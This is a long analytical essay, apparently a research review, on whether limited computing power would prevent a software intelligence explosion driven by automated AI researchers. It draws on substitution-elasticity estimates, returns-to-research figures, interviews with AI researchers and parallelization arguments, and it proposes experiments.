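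Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a follow-up from August 2026, turns an earlier version of these estimates into a rate. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold if computing grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold if it stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With fixed computing, efficiency takes about 13 months to double instead of about 7, so progress is roughly half as fast. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so progress would have been much slower still for researchers who already had it.

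Davidson and Houlden's model already allows for a slowdown of about this size, but the true slowdown could be larger. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant 2-fold benefit for mixture-of-experts, but Forethought cites two studies in which this benefit also grows with scale. The estimated benefit is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Forethought also suspects that training models to reason by rewarding correct answers works poorly in small models, although nobody has measured that as cleanly.

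Other measurements show much faster progress in small models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's accuracy 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months, though that fixed target is now very modest. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing to this speedup. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the computing needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. At the frontier, it attributes most progress to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in training compute, and only a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency to algorithms that all developers shared.

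The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Gundlach and colleagues count arithmetic operations, so they leave out improvements that let chips do the same number of operations faster. They also ran no experiments on better training data. The 8,000-fold figure is the most extreme in its study, and it includes differences between developers and between individual models. Halving the pace therefore seems reasonable for changes to model design, but it is probably too large a reduction for software progress as a whole, which also includes better data and engineering.

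### Advances that become more valuable while they wait

An advance that helps more at larger scale becomes more valuable the longer it goes undiscovered, because computers keep getting larger. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would have been such an obvious improvement over an LSTM that someone would soon have found it. The badly built version might have been only a hundred times better when it should have been a thousand times better. Larger computers can therefore make up for a lack of research judgement.

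This affects a forecast in two opposite ways. Automated researchers could get a large immediate gain from any compute-dependent advance that today's computers could already run but nobody has discovered. But very large advances of this kind are unlikely to stay undiscovered for long while computing power is growing, so there may be few of them left to find.

In an online debate about what would have happened without the Transformer, one participant thought that language models would have stalled. OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a large recurrent network and seen little improvement, and the field would have been left with models of under 100 million parameters. Another participant replied that researchers were already combining attention with LSTMs by 2017, so the outcome depended on what they would have tried next. If they were that close, someone else might have taken the final step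 a year or two later. The Transformer could still have been feasible for ten years before 2017, since attention could also have been invented earlier.

Forethought also argues that a software intelligence explosion could become more likely over time as the scale of computing grows. Each increase in computing may put new algorithms within reach, so there could be much more to discover in an explosion that starts when training runs use 10³² FLOP than in one that starts at 10²⁷. This is speculative, but it weakens any forecast that applies the rate of discovery on the small computers of the past to much larger ones.

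### Testing a hundred ideas at two sizes

A fairly cheap test could settle the disagreement about small experiments. An AI company would list a hundred changes to model design or training that its researchers proposed in one year, including the ones they abandoned. A team that did not know the outcomes would test each change in runs of up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and predict how the hundred would rank at 10²² FLOP. The company would then train all hundred at that size and compare the actual ranking with the predicted one.

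At the previous section's rental price of $105 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, each large run would cost about $10,500, and all hundred about $1 million. A run of 10¹⁸ FLOP would cost about a dollar, so the team could repeat the small tests many times to reduce the effect of luck. The list would have to include the abandoned ideas, because a list of successes contains only changes that somebody already had a reason to try in a large model.

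If the team correctly picked out most of the twenty best changes, it would be typical for an advance to show its benefit in small runs, as the Transformer did. Many past advances would then have been feasible well before they arrived, and automated researchers could find new ones without waiting for large machines. If the team did little better than chance, most past delays would seem to have been caused by a lack of computing power, and a thousand times as many researchers would mostly produce more ideas without yet being able to tell which were good. Even after a good result at 10²², the largest training runs would still be ten thousand times larger. The leading companies could use their own records to check whether results hold across part of that gap, since they have already tried some of the same changes in both small models and their largest ones.

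## How far can thinking replace experiments?

Automated researchers who cannot test every idea in a large model could still get more out of their chips by catching bugs before they spoil a result, stopping failing runs early and rejecting some ideas by reasoning alone. The maximum speedup depends on how far such thinking can replace experiments, and people on both sides of the debate use the same economic formula to estimate it.

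### A formula with a ceiling

The formula combines research labour and experiment compute into a pace of progress:

pace = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both as multiples of today's amounts. Today L, K and the pace all equal 1.
- α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Starting from today's mix, 1% more compute speeds up progress by about α%, and 1% more labour speeds it up by about (1 − α)%.
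- ρ is the *substitution parameter*, which describes how well one input can stand in for the other. At 1, enough labour could replace compute entirely. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so every doubling of labour speeds up progress by the same percentage, without limit. Below 0, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the pace.

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, because it assumes that the two inputs are equally easy to exchange whatever the mix.

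The ceiling is easiest to see when ρ is −1, the weights are equal and compute stays at 1. The formula then simplifies to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L). As labour (L) grows, 0.5/L approaches zero and the pace approaches 2. This is the same as the earlier calculation for an advance that needs thinking and then unavoidable experiments, when each takes half the time.

For any other negative ρ, L^ρ also shrinks to almost nothing as labour grows. What remains is

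ceiling = (1/α)^(1/|ρ|),

where |ρ| is ρ without its minus sign. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, for example, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. The table gives the pace for different amounts of labour, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| ρ | Half the labour | Twice | 100 times | 900 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
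| −0.2 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 6.8 | 13 | 102 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 10 | 30 | none |

Epoch AI used a ρ of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall. Davidson, who disagrees, reports in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. That range alone gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

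### Why past delays cannot choose the row

The rows hardly differ near today's mix of labour and compute. Doubling labour speeds up progress by 33% to 41%, and halving it slows progress by about 30%. Even if the late arrival of the Transformer shows that more researchers would have made a difference, that is consistent with every row, including the one in which the pace can never more than double.

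Larger changes in labour do distinguish the rows, but only for someone who can judge their effect very precisely. In the earlier example, ten times as many researchers would have cut a seven-year delay to either a half or a third of its length, a difference of fourteen months. With equal weights, and starting from the mix of inputs at that time, a half implies a ρ of about −0.8 and a ceiling of 2.4, while a third implies a ρ of about −0.08 and a ceiling of roughly 6,000.

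Judgements about the effect of losing researchers don't help us choose a row either. With a tenth of the labour, the pace falls to 0.32 if ρ is 0, and to 0.18 if ρ is −1. A field with a very low ceiling therefore slows more when it loses researchers than a field with no ceiling does. This weakens Chan and colleagues' argument that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers, and it also weakens the comparison between SlowCorp and NormalCorp. Both slowdowns are plausible, but neither is evidence of a high ceiling.

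The weight α also matters, though Davidson treats it as less important and assumes equal weights. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If companies divide their money sensibly between the two inputs, α should also be about two thirds. The ceiling then falls from 32 to 7.6 at a ρ of −0.2, and from 102 to 15 at a ρ of −0.15.

### Is AI research like a factory?

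Davidson thinks estimates from the rest of the economy are only weak evidence about AI research, and that the true ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. Forecasting the effects of automated research requires extrapolating them to a ratio hundreds or thousands of times higher. The table supports this objection, since its rows look alike at a factor of two. But the objection gives no more reason to expect a high ceiling than a low one.

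Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to 0. Davidson cites Charles Jones's explanation that a sudden influx of workers has to share the existing machines until people invent ways of working that suit the new mix of workers and machines. That might take decades in a factory, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. A sceptic can answer that new research methods also need testing, and that the tests would have to run on the same chips.

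Economists' estimates also count workers without allowing for them becoming smarter or thinking faster. This is a serious gap, because research depends heavily on ability. Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers to compare a company whose researchers were all as good as its median employee with one whose researchers were all as good as its best. The median guess was that the second company would make progress six times faster. A real company would speed up by less than that if all its researchers matched its best, because it would already be faster than a company with only median researchers. The guess also covers only the range of human ability, so it is weak evidence of how much further gains in ability would help.

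One researcher Forethought interviewed argued that noisy results limit how good anyone can get at choosing experiments, and that many people are already good at it. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few far more valuable than the rest. If so, researchers who could pick those few in advance would make much more progress without any extra chips.

#### Cheaper experiments

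Davidson's reply about experiments goes further than the others because he denies that the scarce input, the number of experiments, stays fixed. Like Patel, he points out that better software lets the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments would grow along with labour.

The sceptic answers that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, such as ones that use 1% of a company's computing power. Better algorithms do not allow more of these, because each one uses the same share of the chips as before. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller runs, and repeats his point that software progress did not slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. A company could also stop making its best model more capable for a while and concentrate on training equally capable models with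 less computing power. Its experiments would then need less computing power without falling further behind the frontier.

Whether this reply is right matters a great deal for the feedback loop. Suppose each doubling of software quality doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of ρ, because the ratio of the two inputs stays the same. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, just as it would if experiments did not limit research. If the number of useful experiments stays fixed instead, a negative ρ eventually stops the acceleration.

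#### Other routes, and Davidson's own estimate

The CES formula with a negative ρ describes a process that is only as fast as its slowest part. Davidson suggests that AI research may instead have several routes to better AI, only one of which has to avoid the compute limit. Researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, design better ones, improve the software that surrounds a model, or have models produce better training data. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, takes quite a small fraction of computing and is held back more by a shortage of talent.

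The benefit of speeding up a line of research that needs little computing depends on how many improvements it can yield. If such a line supplies a fifth of today's progress and becomes a hundred times faster, overall progress becomes about twenty times faster, but only until researchers have used up those improvements.

Finally, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. A ceiling below 10 means that trillions of perfectly intelligent researchers, arriving today, could not make AI software improve ten times faster. He reached these judgements after going through what such researchers could do and discussing it with people in the field. He also says that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling and defend it. Some AI researchers have given estimates that imply a low ceiling, as the interviews below show.

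Davidson concludes that compute probably would not block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. With 900 times the labour, though, raising ρ from −0.2 to 0 already increases the speedup from tenfold to thirtyfold. With 100,000 times the labour, it increases the speedup from 20-fold to 316-fold.

He tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. By an explosion he means that effective training compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, grows at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. All of that growth has to come from software. It equals more than ten years of normal software progress if software normally improves threefold a year, or five years if it improves tenfold. An explosion is therefore impossible if bottlenecks keep software progress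 from speeding up at least 10 times in the first case or 5 times in the second.

### What AI companies bought as chips got cheaper

Companies' spending offers a way to estimate ρ for AI research itself. When computing becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company buys more of it. If computing is a good substitute for staff, the company buys so much more that computing's share of its budget grows. If it is a poor substitute, that share shrinks, because extra chips are of little use without more people.

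A reader of Davidson's note thought a very negative ρ was hard to square with AI companies' budgets, because the share spent on computing has not kept falling as computing got cheaper. Experiment compute had grown about a hundred-million-fold in thirteen years, the reader added, and labour by perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become nearly useless by now, yet companies still compete for both. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula, but less so if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments rather than compute, because that number has changed much less.

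In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tested both versions on 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. This gave them an estimate of the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which restates ρ as σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and there is no ceiling, and if σ is below 1, ρ is negative and there is a ceiling.

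| Input combined with labour | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | Good substitutes, no ceiling |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | Almost no substitution, ceiling close to 1 |

A σ of 2.58 means that when computing halves in price relative to staff, companies use about six times as much of it per employee. A σ below 0 is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is close enough to 0 that it could be negative by chance. If σ is 0, more thinking achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

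The two results differ because the price of each arithmetic operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As operations became much cheaper relative to wages, companies bought enough of them to suggest that computing substitutes well for staff. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment nearly their size rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

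Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The first has better data. The second is supported by the fact that taking the size of the largest training runs into account completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The second result, however, depends heavily on a guess. AI companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They define the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so their data show no change in that number. They acknowledge that their estimate of how companies trade off staff against experiments, which relies on these data, "could be badly wrong".

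The assumed ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, and 10% went to final training runs. An error of the same size in every year would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

The first result is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, although they describe all their checks as giving similar results. A σ of 0.89 implies a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of around 300. That still allows a far larger speedup than the near-frontier version does.

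Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They add that nobody knows whether experiments need more compute as the largest training runs grow. They also doubt that the right formula is obvious, because people understand so little about what greater intelligence contributes to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, leaves the different uses of compute in AI research to future work.

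### Returns to research when computing stops growing

Even without a ceiling, fixed compute can prevent progress from accelerating. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, the returns to research, show how.

Chan and colleagues first report estimates of r that use the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. The estimates cover computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the ranges are wide, and only the range for language models, from about 1.1 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1.

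If r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would accelerate quickly. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If software quality starts out doubling every four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half. But the calculation uses an average labour exponent, λ, of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic, and trust the ratio r more than the separate numbers behind it.

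Papers are also a poor measure of effort. The count for language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a feature of the Transformer that owes a great deal to research on images. It also leaves out the work of running experiments. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on what OpenAI used between 2022 and 2025:

- Computing grew about 3.7-fold a year.
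- Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year.
- Software improved about threefold a year.
- Computing made up about two thirds of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a broader range of research costs, raises the figure to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average.

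Research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year if growth in computing is weighted by two thirds and growth in staff by one third. Software improved slightly more slowly, so r is about 0.96. This method is also incomplete, because OpenAI benefits from research done elsewhere. If effort outside the company grew more slowly, the true r would be higher.

All these estimates describe a period when compute and labour grew together, but in a software intelligence explosion only labour grows. If ρ is 0 and compute has a weight of two thirds, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26%, because labour has a weight of one third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r by three. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and the central estimates from papers fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Using the newer figure of tenfold software progress a year with the same inputs would raise 0.96 to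 2.0, but a third of that is still below 1.

With the same weights and no losses from duplicated work, 900 times the labour would still make progress about 9.7 times faster at first. Progress would then slow down as ideas became harder to find.

Davidson reaches the opposite conclusion for the same ρ of 0, saying that the returns to software research look "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. The disagreement is partly about the starting value of r, which was 4 for Davidson and Houlden before they allowed for fixed compute. They also reduced it much less than Ho and Whitfill did. Experiments that need less compute could justify a smaller reduction. If software progress multiplied useful experiments as fast as it multiplied researchers, there would be no reason to divide r by three.

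*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the measured progress came from using larger computers. If so, the historical estimates are also too high, and Chan and colleagues agree that r would be lower with fixed compute.

### Asking researchers about their own projects

Forethought's interviews come closest to an early-invention estimate made by the people involved. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to think of a major project they had worked on for at least a month and estimate how much sooner it would have finished with 900 times the labour. They then asked about the overall pace of progress.

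| Researcher | The past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 3 years' worth in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps much more | 60 years' worth in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in under 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarises the overall speedup as between 2 and 20, which implies a λ between about 0.10 and 0.44. Ten times as many researchers would then have cut a past delay to about four fifths of its length at the low end of that λ range, and to a little over a third at the high end.

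The CES formula gives an equally wide range of values for ρ. With equal weights, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labour implies a ρ of about −1, and a twentyfold speedup implies about −0.07. Researcher 1's highest estimate, a threefold speedup, implies that the maximum speedup is barely above 3. That maximum is well below what Davidson considers plausible, but the estimate comes from a researcher who had done the work.

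The researchers also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster, but ten years' worth to come only about three times faster. That would make sense if the field quickly used up a backlog of feasible ideas and then had to wait for more computing power. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speedups over longer periods, as if improvements would build on one another.

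Much of the disagreement was about how much more people could do with the same chips. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would save 5%, while Researcher 3 expected a tenfold speedup. Researcher 5 thought that removing every bug would speed up experiments by 5%, while two others thought it would make them two to five times faster. One interviewee said that researchers already had to wait for computers to run their experiments, so more labour would not help enormously. Another said that small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them, which AI could reduce, but that some methods work only in large models. For example, training on human feedback worked on GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2.

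The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The scenario also let computing for experiments keep growing at its recent rate and gave the AI workers their own computers as well. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware would stay fixed, so the answers might have been lower.

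### Varying labour and compute on purpose

Ho and Whitfill argue that more modelling of existing data will teach people little, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. Whitfill and Wu also said they planned randomised trials.

Random assignment matters because a successful project tends to attract more computing. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same AI agent using the same model. Runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. But an agent may keep going because its search is going well, so the correlation does not show that a larger budget would have improved a poor run. Companies' internal records have the same problem if managers give more chips to the most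 promising teams.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both labour and experiment compute, but note that this would be expensive. Using AI labour in place of human labour would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be useful for estimating the weight α, but much less useful for estimating the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 33% if the ceiling were 2 and by 41% if there were no ceiling, and no manager could tell those apart. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be about 2 times as fast with the ceiling and 10 times as fast without it. A trial therefore needs very large differences in labour, which companies can now create much more easily with AI agents than by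 hiring people.

Researchers already have some of the tools to test whether more thinking gets more out of a fixed amount of computing. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which an AI research agent uses a single budget to generate data, train models and evaluate them. Experimenters can change the budget without changing anything else. *TasteVal* (2026) separates choosing experiments from coding them. An AI researcher can use up to 40 hours of GPU time over at most 120 hours, while another agent writes and runs the code. A test could combine the two approaches.

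The result would depend on which AI systems took part. *MLS-Bench* (May 2026) gave five agents a limited compute budget to divide among language-model training experiments of different sizes. GPT-5.4 used little of its budget and was the only agent to improve its result, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of its budget and did worse. Agents that choose experiments badly would make thinking look like a poor substitute for compute, even if better researchers could do much more with the same chips. Those models are now several generations old, so the trial would need repeating as AI improves.

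A short trial might also underestimate the ceiling, because the agents would need time to find ways of working that suit abundant labour and scarce chips. The trial would also have to test their discoveries in large models, because the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two results is about whether small experiments are enough. Few organisations outside the leading AI companies have enough computing power to do that. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring those companies to report how much compute limits their progress and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

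## Can many researchers do at once what history did in sequence?

An early-invention estimate is about one advance, with the rest of history unchanged. A large speedup would need many advances to come sooner, but their estimates can't simply be added together, because the delays may overlap. Suppose one estimate is that attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, could have come in 2004 instead of 2014, and another is that the Transformer could have come in 2007 instead of 2017. If both are right, the field would have had the Transformer ten years sooner, not twenty, because the two delays cover mostly the same years.

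The later estimate also depends on the earlier one. Nobody could have built a Transformer in 2007 without attention, so anyone who proposes that date is moving at least two advances to an earlier year. The previous calculation about training a small Transformer on a 2007 graphics card has the same weakness, since the imaginary researcher uses several techniques from later years.

How much faster a larger workforce could have made these advances depends on which of them relied on earlier ones. Researchers can work on independent advances at the same time, but a chain of dependent advances takes at least as long as the sum of its steps.

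### Two branches that met in 2017

The Transformer combined work on language with work on images. On the language side, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a network in 2003 that learned a list of numbers for each word while learning to predict the next word. By 2014 recurrent networks could translate, but they first compressed each sentence into a single summary. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, which let the network look back at every word of the original and weigh its importance. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention without a recurrent network, though only to compare two sentences. The same year, Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues applied attention within a single text but kept the recurrent network. The Transformer used attention within a text, dropped the recurrent network, and stacked the result in many layers.

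In image research, networks with many layers were hard to train. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber let signals skip layers through adjustable gates, an idea they borrowed from the LSTM. Seven months later Kaiming He and colleagues removed the gates and added each layer's input to its output. Transformers also use this *residual connection*.

Attention and residual connections did not depend on each other, and separate groups developed them within about fifteen months. A larger workforce would have gained little by working on the two in parallel, because the field already did. Developing only one of them earlier would not have helped much either. If residual connections had come in 2010, the Transformer still could not have been built until attention was developed. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the *critical path*, and the end result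 can come sooner only if steps on that path do.

It is harder to tell which links were necessary. The Transformer contains attention, so it could not have come first. But attention does not contain a recurrent translator, so someone with Bengio's model could in principle have tried it in 2003. Recurrent translators only made the problem that attention solves obvious, by doing badly on long sentences. *You Could've Invented Transformers* describes an imaginary route to self-attention that includes no recurrent translator.

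AI researchers could break links of this kind by trying designs that nobody yet has a reason to try, although most of the trials would fail and each would use computing power. Other steps can be done in any order. In the essay, automated search chooses among ways of keeping signals in a steady range, and it could test many at once.

### What AlexNet needed

Some advances depend on so many others that no single change would have made them happen much earlier. Soon after rebuilding the 1989 digit reader, Karpathy wrote a post, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, asking what could have made AlexNet happen ten years earlier. He found it hard to name any one thing.

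AlexNet's design and training method would have looked very familiar to LeCun in 1989. Karpathy gives most of the credit to people who improved the hardware, data and software that AlexNet relied on. Engineers made chips faster and hard drives bigger. Google's image search supplied the first labels for ImageNet's pictures, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk cleaned them up. Others developed GPUs and CUDA, the software for programming them. The three people who built AlexNet did the "final assembly". A reader replied with an older example: James Watt's improved steam engine leaked until John Wilkinson's technique for boring cannon produced cylinders that fitted their pistons.

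Once the parts existed, researchers put them together quickly. In 2011, Dan Ciresan and colleagues were already training similar networks on GPUs and winning image-recognition contests with them.

Most of Karpathy's examples are hardware, data or services, which automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not have supplied. AlexNet is therefore poor evidence that research labour alone would produce a large speedup. But requirements can be met in parallel if they don't depend on each other. Building bigger hard drives, for example, did not depend on better image search. Where the supporting work is software, AI systems could do thousands of pieces of it at the same time.

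### When more researchers stop helping

A firm that doubles its workers and machines can at least make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, points out that this may not hold for research. Two teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing because everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers help only if they can split the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

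The λ rule allows for some duplication, but it assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with a reason to doubt this. A growing workforce might first divide up the tasks that are easiest to split, leaving later recruits with tasks that are harder to split. λ would then fall as the workforce grew. Suppose the first tenfold increase doubles the pace, the next multiplies it by 1.5 and the one after that by 1.2. Then 900 times the labour makes progress about 3.6 times faster, compared with 8 times faster under a constant λ.

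Trammell's 2026 model adds a limit that can itself rise. *Parallelization technology* is his term for whatever lets researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. One example is Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project make good use of more computing power. At any moment,

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelization technology can put to use).

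Trammell thinks that fields have usually been short of research inputs, because parallelization technology improved quickly enough to keep up. Automation could increase the inputs so fast that the technology becomes the limit. He describes three cases:

- **Ordinary explosion.** Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, so it never gets in the way and the standard models still apply.
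- **Slower explosion.** It improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than the technological frontier advances. Progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- **Faster but steady growth.** It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

A made-up example shows how much these differ. Suppose each doubling of AI technology lets the same chips run four times as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes twice as much research. Suppose also that the pace is proportional to effective research (a λ of 1) and that the first doubling takes six months.

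| Researchers who can usefully work at once, after each doubling | Time for the next doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many | half as long | the equation reaches infinity after 12 months |
| 3 times as many | two thirds as long | the equation reaches infinity after 18 months |
| twice as many | the same | one doubling every six months |

Historical growth rates are the usual evidence for r, the returns to research, but they can't show which row is right. Past workforces may have been small enough for the tools of their time to coordinate. In that case, the limit did not affect past growth, and the historical data are consistent with all three futures. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

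Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a supplement that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, because people have to solve some problems in sequence. Evidence from past delays has the same weakness. Even a correct judgement about what ten times as many researchers would have achieved in 2010 would not show how many could have worked together before they got in one another's way.

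### Waiting for results and for each other

Trammell shows that no number of chips would let researchers avoid waiting by running every experiment at once. His example is a model with 10 trillion parameters, each of which can only be 0 or 1. It has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. A device that stored them all with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

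Real research therefore has to use earlier results to choose what to try next. Each training run is also sequential, because each adjustment to the model starts from the one before. With more chips, researchers can do more training runs at once, but shortening any single run takes faster chips or another technical advance.

Trammell's other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and fit their findings together. AI systems have some advantages over people in doing this. New copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones, and they can exchange code and experiment records without years of education. They also presumably won't leave to found rival companies. Trammell thinks automation could greatly increase the number of researchers who can work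 together, but only once. After that, the number would again rise only as fast as parallelization technology improved.

Their similarity is also a weakness, because copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. If every copy overlooks the same idea, adding more copies will not lead to its discovery any sooner. He expects developers to overcome this eventually, because they can alter neural networks much more freely than human brains. AI researchers could also become more intelligent, which would speed up progress without increasing the number that have to coordinate.

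### Five advances in fifteen months

Suppose a field made five advances in ten years, and each needed a three-month training run that could not start until the previous advance was complete. Three months is realistic, since Chan and colleagues report that training runs can now take that long or longer. The five runs take fifteen months however many researchers the field has, so the earlier ceiling formula gives a maximum speedup of 120 months/15 months, or 8. Treating the five advances as independent would wrongly put all the runs in the same three months and give a speedup of 40.

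The speedup would be below 8, because the other 105 months of work would still take some time. If 900 times the labour made that work 8 times faster, the ten years of work would take about 28 months, a speedup of a little over 4. If it made that work 26 times faster, the overall speedup would be 6.3.

Several changes would raise the ceiling:

| Change | Time for the runs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
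| none | 15 months | 8 |
| two of the five advances can proceed side by side | 12 months | 10 |
| researchers guess one step ahead | 9 months | 13 |
| chips run twice as fast | 7.5 months | 16 |
| one-month runs are enough | 5 months | 24 |

Smaller runs could help most. The larger Transformer of 2017 trained in three and a half days, and five runs of that length would take less than three weeks. But its inventors tested many versions, and the ceiling depends on how many rounds of tests had to follow one another. With ten rounds for each advance, the five advances would take 175 days and the ceiling would be about 21. Chan and colleagues mention that making training more efficient, or repeatedly improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, could also save time, but they consider it unclear how much either can help.

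A software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens without faster chips. A company could shorten a run by spreading it over more of its chips, up to a point, but then it couldn't use those chips for other experiments.

Guessing ahead means starting the next run before the last one has finished. Suppose each run has four plausible outcomes that call for different follow-ups. The company could train the first model alongside four versions of the second, then keep the version that fits the result. That takes five runs at once and saves three months. Doing the whole chain this way would take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 runs at once, each with a tiny share of the chips. Researchers with good enough judgement to narrow four outcomes to two would need only 31. Better thinking can therefore replace some of the waiting, but the computing needed rises steeply with each further step.

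### Growing teams of AI agents

Trammell proposes an experiment to find the limit. Researchers would give ever larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, train more efficiently. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in the way, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. The experiment has to separate this effect from the slowdown that comes as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

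His technical paper suggests another approach, which is to study the improvements people have made in a public contest to train a NanoGPT model as fast as possible. If the improvements work independently, a large team could have found them all at once. If many help only when combined with earlier ones, they probably had to come in sequence.

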